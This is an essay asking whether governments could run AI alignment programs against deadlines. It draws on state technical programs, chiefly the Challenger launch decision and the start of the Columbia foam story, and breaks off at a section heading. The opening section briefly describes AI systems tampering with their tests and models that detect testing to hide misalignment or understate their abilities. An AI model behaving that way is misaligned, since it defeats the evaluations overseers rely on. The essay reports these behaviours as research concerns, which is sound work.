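# Can Governments Run Exacting Technical Safety Programs Against a Deadline?

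## The question and its terms

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Private companies build the most advanced systems and do much of this work themselves. The question is whether a government that took charge of alignment could get the technical work right in time. Government control is already being debated. In November 2024, a US commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, as Lawfare reported. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for public ownership, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against government control.

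No government has yet completed a large alignment program, so most of the evidence has to come from older state programs that had to meet exact technical standards by a deadline. These include the programs that built the atomic bomb, landed people on the Moon and flew the Space Shuttle.

### What alignment involves

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behavior line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs score well on some measure. The measure may be a poor stand-in for what the developers wanted, a fault the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. For instance, a system scored on whether software passes its tests can learn to tamper with the tests. Even if the measure is sound, the system may learn a goal that fits the training examples but leads to unintended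 behavior in new circumstances, which the report calls goal misgeneralisation.

Testing catches many such faults while people can still judge the system's work. Once they can't, supervisors must check answers that none of them could have produced, a problem that researchers call scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on it only in limited scenarios, and no documented case of a leading developer using such methods in production. The tests also become less trustworthy. A model that can tell when someone is testing it may understate its harmful abilities or hide its misalignment, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides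 the task into stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, which researchers usually call control, and designing systems that do not attempt them, which is alignment proper.

### Four forms of state-run effort

A government could hire the researchers itself. The UK AI Security Institute is an agency laboratory of this kind. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This arrangement gives the state its own experts, provided it can recruit and keep people whom AI companies also want.

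At a contractor-run national laboratory, the government funds the work and sets the task, while a university or company employs the scientists. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, this way from 1943. The arrangement avoids civil service rules on hiring and pay, but the government still needs enough experts of its own to judge the contractor's work.

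Grants to outside researchers cost less and give a government less control. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched in 2025, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, or roughly £450,000 each. Grants on this scale can broaden a field, but the government cannot use them to get a result by a given month, because the researchers choose their own problems and work at their own pace.

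Inspection leaves the research with private developers. The government sets a standard, sends people to examine the work and, if the law allows, can refuse permission to proceed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar when it stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Inspection is state-run only in a loose sense. An agency that runs its own laboratory is under pressure to meet the deadline while also judging whether the product is safe, whereas under inspection that pressure falls on the company and the inspector can take longer.

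### Precision, deadlines and expertise

Technical precision is the need for a result to be right within a narrow tolerance, where a small error can make the whole project fail. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 to such an error. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) recount the official explanation in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. The landing legs produced a false signal as they unfolded during the descent, and the onboard software registered the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, software and engines all performed as specified, but the designers had failed to allow for one interaction between them.

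Precision also needs an agreed target, and alignment does not quite have one. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find that the term covers three ideals: that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, that it does not worsen undesirable trends in society, and that it does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. Progress on one can set back another. A model that makes fewer factual errors is more reliable, but a researcher who fears an AI takeover may object that this also makes a system with the wrong goals more competent. A ministry that wrote "aligned" into a contract without saying which ideal it meant would have no standard to hold the contractor to.

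Deadline pressure exists when a date is fixed or politically hard to miss, so that delay hurts the people judging whether the work is ready. Before the Columbia accident of 2003, NASA gave its Shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down, in seconds, to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. Managers were still saying that safety came first, but Leveson and colleagues think the screensaver reinforced a different message. In AI alignment, the deadline depends on how fast AI companies improve their systems, and no official has set it. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, said in a UK government press release that alignment research was not moving fast enough.

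Expertise is uneven when some people in a program understand the technical problem and others who decide or carry out the work do not. In 1987 a car ferry capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. Separate groups had made the decisions about the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could look correct to the people who made it, but the knowledge that would have prevented the accident was split among the groups, and none of them knew how their decisions would combine with the rest.

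### Safety as the product and safety as a limit

Leveson and colleagues distinguish organizations that produce safety, as air traffic control does by keeping aircraft apart, from those that produce something else within safety limits, as a chemical plant does. They point out that the surest way to satisfy the plant's safety limits is never to build it. A manager whose product is safety can put it first without giving up much else, but someone who has to launch a spacecraft or deliver a bomb must repeatedly decide how much risk to accept for the sake of the goal.

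An organization can move from one side to the other. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier's crew flies mainly to train and can call off flights in bad weather without much loss. In wartime, the same crew works for planners who want speed, and the safety of the aircraft, or even the ship, may no longer come first.

In a state-run alignment effort, safety could be either the product or a constraint on another goal. It is the product if an agency only funds or conducts alignment research, and the main danger of a deadline is then that the results arrive late or wrong. If the government also builds the advanced AI, alignment constrains a program whose goal is capability, and every unsolved problem is a reason to delay. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines such a project, run by the US government to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly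 all mental work), and puts continuous assessment of how hard alignment is proving among its first priorities. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list as an open research question how such a project could recognize that its strategy had become too dangerous.

Recognizing it would not be enough. A 2023 essay on AI companies, *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, describes what happens when managers try to stop. Staff with nothing to do fear for their jobs or drift back to the paused work. Researchers who disagree can leave and continue elsewhere. Most of this would also apply to a government laboratory, although a government could use the law to restrict work elsewhere.

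### Two theories of accidents

Two schools of sociology disagree about whether good organization can make a dangerous technology safe.

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The theory concerns systems with two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that no designer expected and no operator can follow at the time. Tight coupling means that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Small faults occur in every large system, and in one with both properties they will sometimes combine and make the whole system fail. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway.

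The theory predicts that such systems will occasionally have serious accidents no matter what management does. It also predicts that backup devices will help less than expected, because each one adds complexity and encourages people to take risks. Misplaced trust in a backup seal, for example, contributed to the Challenger accident of 1986. On this view, dividing a system into separate modules helps because it keeps a failure from spreading. Perrow would abandon a system that can't be divided this way if its failure could be catastrophic.

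High reliability theory began with organizations that seemed to have avoided this fate. *Advancing Organizational Reliability* dates the work to the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, where Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began it and Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied air traffic control, electricity grids and US Navy aircraft carriers, and found common habits: a constant preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to accept simple explanations, close attention to daily operations, and a readiness to let the people who know the work decide, whatever their rank, so that even the most junior sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. The theory predicts that an organization with these habits can run a hazardous technology for years with very few serious accidents, even where Perrow would expect them.

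The two theories give different advice to a government planning an alignment program. A follower of Perrow would first ask whether the program's design allows a single misjudged model to do irreversible harm before anyone notices. The Berkeley researchers would ask which staff members are free to call a halt.

Leveson and colleagues argue that both theories are inadequate. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet when Leveson and colleagues wrote their paper, more than 60 years into the nuclear age, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, and airliners seldom crashed. Mining, which ranks low on Perrow's scale, has always been dangerous. Perrow had conceded that he might have inferred how complex an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. He also changed how he classified the Fukushima nuclear disaster.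 In a 2011 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he presented it as an example of what complex, tightly coupled systems produce. By the end of 2012, the plant's owner, TEPCO, had admitted that it ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and Perrow now attributed Fukushima, along with Chernobyl, to management failure.

The objection to the Berkeley school matters more for alignment. La Porte and a co-author wrote that people in the organizations they studied "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", and that the technology changed slowly. Carrier aviation went through only a few major changes in about 75 years. Alignment researchers have neither advantage. The junior sailor's authority also depends on the fact that aborting a carrier landing is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft.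 Withholding a doubtful AI model seems similarly safe if nobody else is about to release a comparable one, but it may be dangerous if a rival is.

Good habits also take time to build. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* cites a group of hospitals in Iowa that set out to copy high reliability organizations and reported far fewer serious safety events after eight years. The essay expresses uncertainty about whether to believe the figures. Even if they are accurate, improvement was slow in a field where mistakes show up quickly and everyone agrees on what counts as one.

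### What case studies can show

A well-documented case can show how something happens, such as how a warning got lost between two offices or how a team met a date that most people thought impossible. One success refutes the claim that governments can never do such work, but even many famous cases cannot show how often they succeed, because people remember programs for their extreme results. If managers overruled their engineers before a disaster, we also need to know how often managers overruled engineers and no disaster followed, and few historians study those cases. Leveson and colleagues make the same complaint about researchers who choose organizations for their good safety records and then credit those records to whatever practices they find there.

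Most of the well-documented cases are also American. Presidential commissions, congressional hearings and declassified archives have left an unusually full record of US failures. The theory has a similar slant, as Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* shows by tracing the American roots of the Berkeley group. A state with a different civil service, or one that punishes bad news, may fail in other ways.

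"Government" describes many of these programs only loosely. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, and Grumman built the craft that landed on the Moon. The state supplied the money, the priority and the final decision, but private firms did much of the engineering, so a program's success or failure is seldom evidence about civil servants alone.

Another doubt is whether the most famous case fits at all. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. This objection is weaker for evidence about how people behave under a deadline, which depends little on what they are building, and stronger for evidence about how anyone could know that the product was ready.

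To judge governments fairly, we also need to compare them with the alternative, which at present is private AI developers working against their own deadlines. Perrow's list of disasters that followed from management failure includes four at operations run by private companies: Bhopal, the Exxon Valdez, BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and Fukushima.

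## Schedule pressure and engineering judgement: Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended against launching in the cold, and their managers had overruled them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster, where the seals failed to hold back hot gas. It also questioned almost everyone who took part in the launch decision, so its records show in unusual detail how a government program handled a technical warning hours before a launch.

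### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Where two cases met, the rim of one fitted into a slot in the rim of the other, and two rubber O-rings ran around the joint to seal the gap. Putty in front of the rings was supposed to shield them from heat. When the motor lit, gas pressure would push the primary ring into the gap within a fraction of a second. If that ring failed, the secondary ring behind it was meant to seal the gap.

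In 1977 Thiokol engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor and found that the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol had expected the pressure to tighten it. This movement, called joint rotation, could leave the secondary O-ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that year that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos repeating the objection, in 1978 and 1979, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

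NASA first classified the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that its failure could kill the crew but that it had a backup. In December 1982 Marshall removed the R, for redundancy, after more tests convinced its managers that the secondary ring stopped working once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. The Shuttle's rules required a backup for such a part. NASA waived that requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two officials told the Commission that the purpose of the waiver was to let that flight go ahead, but Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol kept describing the secondary ring as a backup for another three years.

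### How damage became acceptable

Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them. The flight succeeded, and Marshall did not mention the damage at the senior review before the next one. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, and NASA accepted this margin of about 5 percent as a reason to keep flying.

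In April 1985, hot gas eroded a primary ring at a nozzle joint, near the bottom of a booster, to a depth of 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. The primary ring had never sealed. The secondary ring held, although the gas had begun to erode it too. Marshall's explanation was that putty had hidden a bad ring during the leak check before launch, when technicians pumped air between the two rings. They had used 100 pounds per square inch at that joint, and Marshall now raised the pressure to 200, as it had already done for the field joints between the cases. The higher pressure made the check more reliable, but engineers at both organizations knew that it also blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings.

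Richard Feynman, a physicist who served on the Commission, attacked the reasoning behind these margins in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion on one flight went only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, because engineers designed the beam not to crack. Thiokol's formula for predicting erosion was also a curve fitted to scattered data. Some points were at twice the predicted value and others at half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted should have surprised nobody.

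Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded to the April damage by imposing a launch constraint in July 1985. The constraint was supposed to stop the Shuttle from flying until engineers had solved the problem or shown why it would not recur, but he then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved launches did not know it existed. In December, Brian Russell of Thiokol asked for the O-ring problem to be closed in the tracking system, although the company was still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request and that clerks closed the entry by mistake. Either way, the constraint did not come up at Challenger's readiness review.

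Information about cold weather was lost in a similar way. In January 1985 a Shuttle had flown with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then, and inspectors found jet-black soot behind two primary rings. Thiokol warned Marshall that low temperature made such leaks more likely. The 18-page briefing that contained this warning was reduced to a single chart for the senior review, and the chart omitted temperature.

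Thiokol then tested how well the rubber sprang back after being squeezed. At 100°F a ring stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. It lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F it still had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol estimated that a secondary ring that had not sealed within about a third of a second of ignition had only a slight chance of sealing at all. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, that a field joint could fail with "loss of human life". Three weeks later Thiokol and Marshall managers told NASA headquarters that flying was safe as long as the joints passed the leak check and met two other conditions.

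### The planned flight rate

NASA had promised Congress and its customers that the Shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap, which required frequent launches. One early plan called for a mission every week. By 1985 the goal was 24 flights a year by 1990, but NASA strained to fly nine in 1985 and had scheduled 15 for 1986. According to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the Commission thought the country's reliance on the Shuttle had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

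Much of the strain was on spare parts and staff, not O-rings. The Commission found that NASA had received only 65 percent of the spare parts it needed, and that technicians took 45 parts from other Shuttles to prepare Challenger. Some contract employees at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida worked 72 hours a week or more.

The schedule also affected what people knew about the seals. NASA held Challenger's senior readiness review on January 15, while the previous mission was still in orbit. That mission had launched with its joints at 58°F. The inspection of its boosters ended on January 19 and found another eroded ring in a field joint. Marshall had the result in time for its own review the day before Challenger's launch, but the senior review had already taken place.

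After the accident, rumors spread that someone outside NASA had demanded a launch, perhaps in time for the President's State of the Union address. Everyone with a key role in the decision denied this under oath. The Commission found no evidence of such a demand, but it did find pressure from NASA's own commitments.

### The night before launch

On January 27, managers called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. They asked everyone involved to report any concerns, and nobody mentioned the boosters. That afternoon Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. He gathered the seal engineers, who were alarmed because they had no flight experience at temperatures near that low.

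In the first telephone conference, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon to launch. Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood this as a request for delay and advised telling Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole Shuttle program from Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and told the Commission that he himself had decided not to involve Aldrich.

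The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers had faxed their charts, some handwritten. Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rings and slow their movement into the gap, but he could not quantify the danger when asked. Someone pointed out that soot had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Lund then presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

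George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that no existing launch rule mentioned the temperature of the joints. Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and under that rule the Shuttle might not fly until April. Mulloy also had some support from two tests at 30°F in which a ring had sealed quickly enough, though in a test device rather than a real joint. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty.

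According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favor of launching during those thirty minutes. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the problem again with a sketch and photographs of the soot, and gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said that they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

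Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, had been arguing with the NASA managers in Florida about the range of conditions in which the motor was qualified to work. The lower limit was supposedly 40°F. Mulloy replied that this figure referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald found this absurd, because so much fuel would cool by only a few degrees even after several hours at 100 below zero. As Mulloy interpreted it, the requirement limited a temperature that was almost no guide to the condition of the seals.

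Around 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They reported that rough seas had driven off the recovery ships and that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered a matter for his own level and already resolved. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

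### Having to prove the launch unsafe

Normally Marshall made Thiokol defend its claim that the motor was ready to fly. Lund told the Commission that the roles had switched that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he recognized this only days later, but Boisjoly had sensed it during the meeting.

When evidence is weak, the side that has to prove its case usually loses. Thiokol had one flight at 53°F, a few bench tests and a plausible explanation of how cold could cause a leak, which was too little to prove either that the joint would fail or that it would hold. The usual rule required proof that a launch was safe, so this uncertainty would have been a reason to wait, but that night it became a reason to launch because the engineers were expected to prove that the joint would fail.

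The engineers could not have met the new standard even with much better data, a point Feynman made to Boisjoly at a hearing. Five of Challenger's six field joints held, so a convincing proof that the seals would fail in the cold would have been wrong about five of them.

### What the temperature data showed

The managers looked at how past damage related to temperature, but they considered only the flights with damage. Seven earlier flights had damaged rings in the field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Plotted on their own, these points are spread over the whole temperature range, so it's easy to conclude that damage can occur at any temperature.

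Such a plot can't show how often damage occurs at a given temperature, because it omits the flights that came back clean. There were 24 flights before Challenger, but one lost its boosters at sea, which leaves 23 that engineers could inspect. The Commission's flight-by-flight record gives these counts:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights inspected | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
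| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

All 16 clean flights took place at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 250. NASA's increase in the leak-check pressure at the field joints to 200 pounds is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it also appears among the 15 flights after the change. Damage occurred on all four of the cold flights in that group and only two of the other 11, which would happen by chance about once in 90 times.

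A logistic curve turns the same data into a probability for each temperature. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and assumes that the logarithm of the odds changes by a fixed amount with each degree. Fitted to the 23 flights, with T as the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and p as the chance that at least one field-joint ring suffers damage, the curve is approximately:

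log(p / (1 − p)) = 15.04 − 0.232 × T

Each degree of cooling therefore multiplies the odds of damage by about 1.26. Solving for p gives these results:

| Temperature | Log-odds | Chance of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | −2.36 | 9% |
| 65°F | −0.04 | 49% |
| 31°F | 7.85 | more than 99.9% |

These coefficients come from the version of the data that statisticians usually fit, which differs from the Commission's table in the temperatures of two flights. Using the Commission's figures changes the answers by only about a percentage point.

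The estimate for 31°F, Challenger's joint temperature, needs more caution than the other two. That temperature is 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, and no flight data show that the curve keeps its shape that far down. Even if it does, 23 flights are so few that the 95 percent confidence interval at 31°F runs from about an even chance to near-certainty. Thiokol's bench tests are a better reason to expect trouble in the cold, because they showed how it would arise.

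The curve also gives a 94 percent chance of damage at 53°F, the limit that the engineers had proposed. They had picked the coldest temperature at which the Shuttle had flown, which was defensible as a refusal to go beyond experience. But the flight at that temperature also had the worst soot, which made the limit hard to defend when Mulloy asked whether it was logical to require 53°F to fly.

All seven flights with damaged field joints returned safely. For a joint to fail catastrophically, gas has to get past the primary ring and then the secondary ring as well. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used the data available before the launch to estimate that the probability of such a failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F and would have been about 2 percent at 60°F.

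A University of Waterloo teaching note uses the episode to warn students against judging a trend from part of the data. A National Academies committee that reviewed NASA's methods after the accident also used the O-rings to demonstrate trend analysis. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done such an analysis before January 1986. The engineers had only an afternoon to prepare their case, but the two organizations had had a year since the 53°F flight. They could have drawn the full plot without any statistics by including the launch temperatures of the flights on which nothing went wrong.

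### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a Shuttle was to be lost on a given flight. Working engineers put the odds at about 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The Shuttle's record could not settle the disagreement. If the true risk was 1 in 100, NASA still had a 79 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. The record of older solid-fuel rockets was more informative, with 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the rate for a mature design a little below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each Shuttle used two such rockets. NASA's managers replied that the older rockets carried no crew, and that the probability of success with a crew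 aboard was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. By the program's end in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, a rate of 1 in 68.

Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. For the Shuttle's main engines, Marshall's engineers estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, and the managers above them again said 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that built the engines, said 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA suggested 1 or 2 in 100. Working for the manufacturer may have encouraged optimism almost as much as being a manager did.

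NASA relaxed its standards for the Shuttle's engines, as it had for the O-rings. It originally required sample parts to run without failure for twice as long as it planned to use them. When cracks appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, officials made 1,375 seconds the limit. This removed the factor of two and let blades run for as long as it had taken a crack to appear. Officials then counted a blade as a failure only if it broke. Feynman found no similar relaxing of standards in the way NASA checked the Shuttle's flight software.

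Feynman thought the schedule caused much of this. Engineers could not work fast enough to meet both the original safety criteria and the launch dates, so officials altered the criteria, "often with apparently logical arguments", to certify flights on time. Feynman offered two possible explanations for the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. They might have been trying to reassure the government and protect their funding, or they might have sincerely believed it.

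### Misconduct or mistake

Later accounts of the disaster divide along the same two possibilities. In one kind of account, managers knew the joint was dangerous and accepted the risk to keep the schedule. According to *Power to Explore*, the official history of the Marshall center, the Commission found that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, of the hazard. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice Situated Action and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls the theory behind such accounts the "amoral calculator" model, in which a firm breaks a rule when it expects to gain more than it will lose.

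In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, sociologist Diane Vaughan recalls that the case first looked to her like typical misconduct, with production pressure, broken rules and managers who knew about the flaws. She changed her mind after years in the archives. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, she argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake by people who thought they were following the rules. She calls the process that led to it normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known defect because earlier occurrences did no visible harm. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* presents the book as dismantling the Commission's account. That overstates the difference, since the Commission also wrote that NASA and Thiokol "came to accept erosion and blow-by as unavoidable".

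Vaughan acknowledges that the schedule mattered. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, quotes her listing production pressures alongside allegiance to hierarchy and rule-following as parts of the agency's culture, and notes that she saw the same pattern in the loss of Columbia. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary from a US health agency, adds her point that groups inside NASA each held part of the knowledge and tended not to share it.

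Normalization explains the years before 1986 better than calculation does. Engineers and managers accepted the O-ring damage together, in writing, with tests and margins attached. Russell, who asked for the problem to be closed, was an engineer on the team trying to fix it. Even Boisjoly's charts on the evening before the launch included the reasons for continuing to fly under normal conditions. A launch that managers expected to fail would also have hurt the schedule, since the accident grounded the Shuttle for more than two and a half years.

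It explains the final evening less well. NASA had justified the earlier damage as within its experience, and 31°F was plainly outside that experience. The engineers had not come to accept such cold, and they said so. To explain why they were overruled, we need Marshall's impatience and Thiokol's fear of offending an important customer. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer". Six months earlier, Boisjoly had warned in a memo that NASA might give the contract to a competitor.

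Private records could help decide between the two accounts. If managers were gambling, their notes or conversations from the time should contain higher estimates of the danger than they gave in meetings, whereas the estimates should match if they had normalized the defect. The testimony is weak evidence because every witness had a reason after the accident to claim they had been sincere.

Another test is whether managers hid the problem from people who could have stopped them, and the record on this is mixed. In August 1985 they gave headquarters a briefing on the erosion that the Commission thought was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. But they did not report the launch constraint, and they did not tell Aldrich about Thiokol's objections even though they had him on the telephone.

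The same managers heeded written rules even when they had strong reasons to avoid delay. On January 27 NASA postponed a launch because of crosswinds, and that night Mulloy called Aldrich about the recovery ships because the weather in the recovery area was outside a written limit. This fits Vaughan's picture of people who obeyed their rules and did not see a danger that the rules left out. But managers who were knowingly gambling to keep the schedule might also have obeyed written rules, because breaking one is easier to punish. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need cases in which the schedule was slack and no rule applied. Managers who were gambling for the schedule should then have stopped to fix the joint, while managers who had come to see erosion as normal would have flown anyway.

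The remedy depends on whether managers knowingly took a risk. Heavier penalties might deter managers who do, but would have little effect on those who sincerely think the risk is small. To correct that misjudgment, the program needs someone who remembers the original standard, has no launch date to meet, and can insist that an O-ring designed never to burn has failed when it burns.

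## Warnings that do not reach the decision: Columbia and Chernobyl

On February 1, 2003, the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven crew members. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had fallen off the external fuel tank and broken a hole in the front edge of the left wing. As the shuttle descended, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure. Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, and some of them spent much of the flight trying to learn how serious it was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs how their questions were handled, sometimes minute by minute.

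### How foam became a maintenance matter

NASA originally required that the tank shed no debris and that nothing hit the Shuttle with more than trivial force, but no mission ever met these requirements. The foam that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation near the struts that joined the tank to the Shuttle. Foam had come off this ramp on at least seven flights, about one in ten of those with usable pictures. NASA did not identify two of the seven until the Board had it review old film.

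Under NASA's rules, managers who declared an "In-Flight Anomaly" had to resolve it, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. They declared one in 1983, after the first known loss of foam from the ramp, and closed it once technicians had repaired the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, with no mention in the paperwork of fixing the foam. In 1992 another piece of foam caused the largest area of tile damage that NASA had yet seen. One office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". Managers came to use the two labels almost interchangeably, although an accepted risk is still a safety issue. They began to treat foam loss as a question of how long repairs would take between flights, which the Board cited as a case of Vaughan's normalization of deviance.

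NASA had once treated debris differently. In 1988 material from a booster rocket hit Atlantis, and controllers had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. The Shuttle landed with 707 dents and a missing tile. A thick aluminum plate happened to lie under the missing tile, and the mission's commander told the Board that hot gas might otherwise have burned through. NASA changed the booster material, but the close call had little effect on how managers thought about foam.

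In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, a piece of foam about a foot long from the bipod ramp hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as managers had done after every earlier loss of ramp foam they knew of. Managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause, due after the next launch, and later moved the due date past Columbia's flight.

At the readiness review for the next launch, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had never endangered a flight and that the risk was no higher than before. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would not shed foam, but the Board's own count implied about 90 percent. The office had left out three known foam losses and in effect counted flights without photographs as undamaged. Managers had also misjudged the O-rings before Challenger by leaving out data,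 in that case the flights without damage.

### The February 2004 target

The International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and in 2001 NASA adopted a plan to win back the confidence of the White House and Congress. The plan led to a launch date of February 19, 2004 for Node 2, a module that would complete the core of the American part of the station. The date was realistic when managers approved it, but technical problems then grounded the shuttle fleet, and by late summer 2002 NASA would have needed ten flights in less than 16 months to meet it.

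Managers briefed the NASA Administrator every month, and typically more than half of their slides were about the days of margin left before the Node 2 launch. In December 2002 they thought it would probably be one to two months late, but they kept the target. The flight that followed the October foam loss also had to bring home a station crew. If it had slipped beyond early December, the crew would have exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date.

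Senior officials told the Board that the date had put no undue pressure on anyone, but the workforce disagreed, and the Board believed the workers. The Board's evidence that the date changed the decision about foam is circumstantial, and the Board wrote only that the schedule "appears to have influenced" managers.

There is stronger evidence of what managers were thinking about once Columbia was in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, was also due to help manage the next launch. On January 21 she reread the argument for flying after the October foam loss and wrote to her superior that it "was lousy then and still is". A bad argument meant that the next launch might have to wait and that nobody had good grounds for thinking Columbia was safe. Ham followed up the possible launch delay.

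### Three requests for pictures

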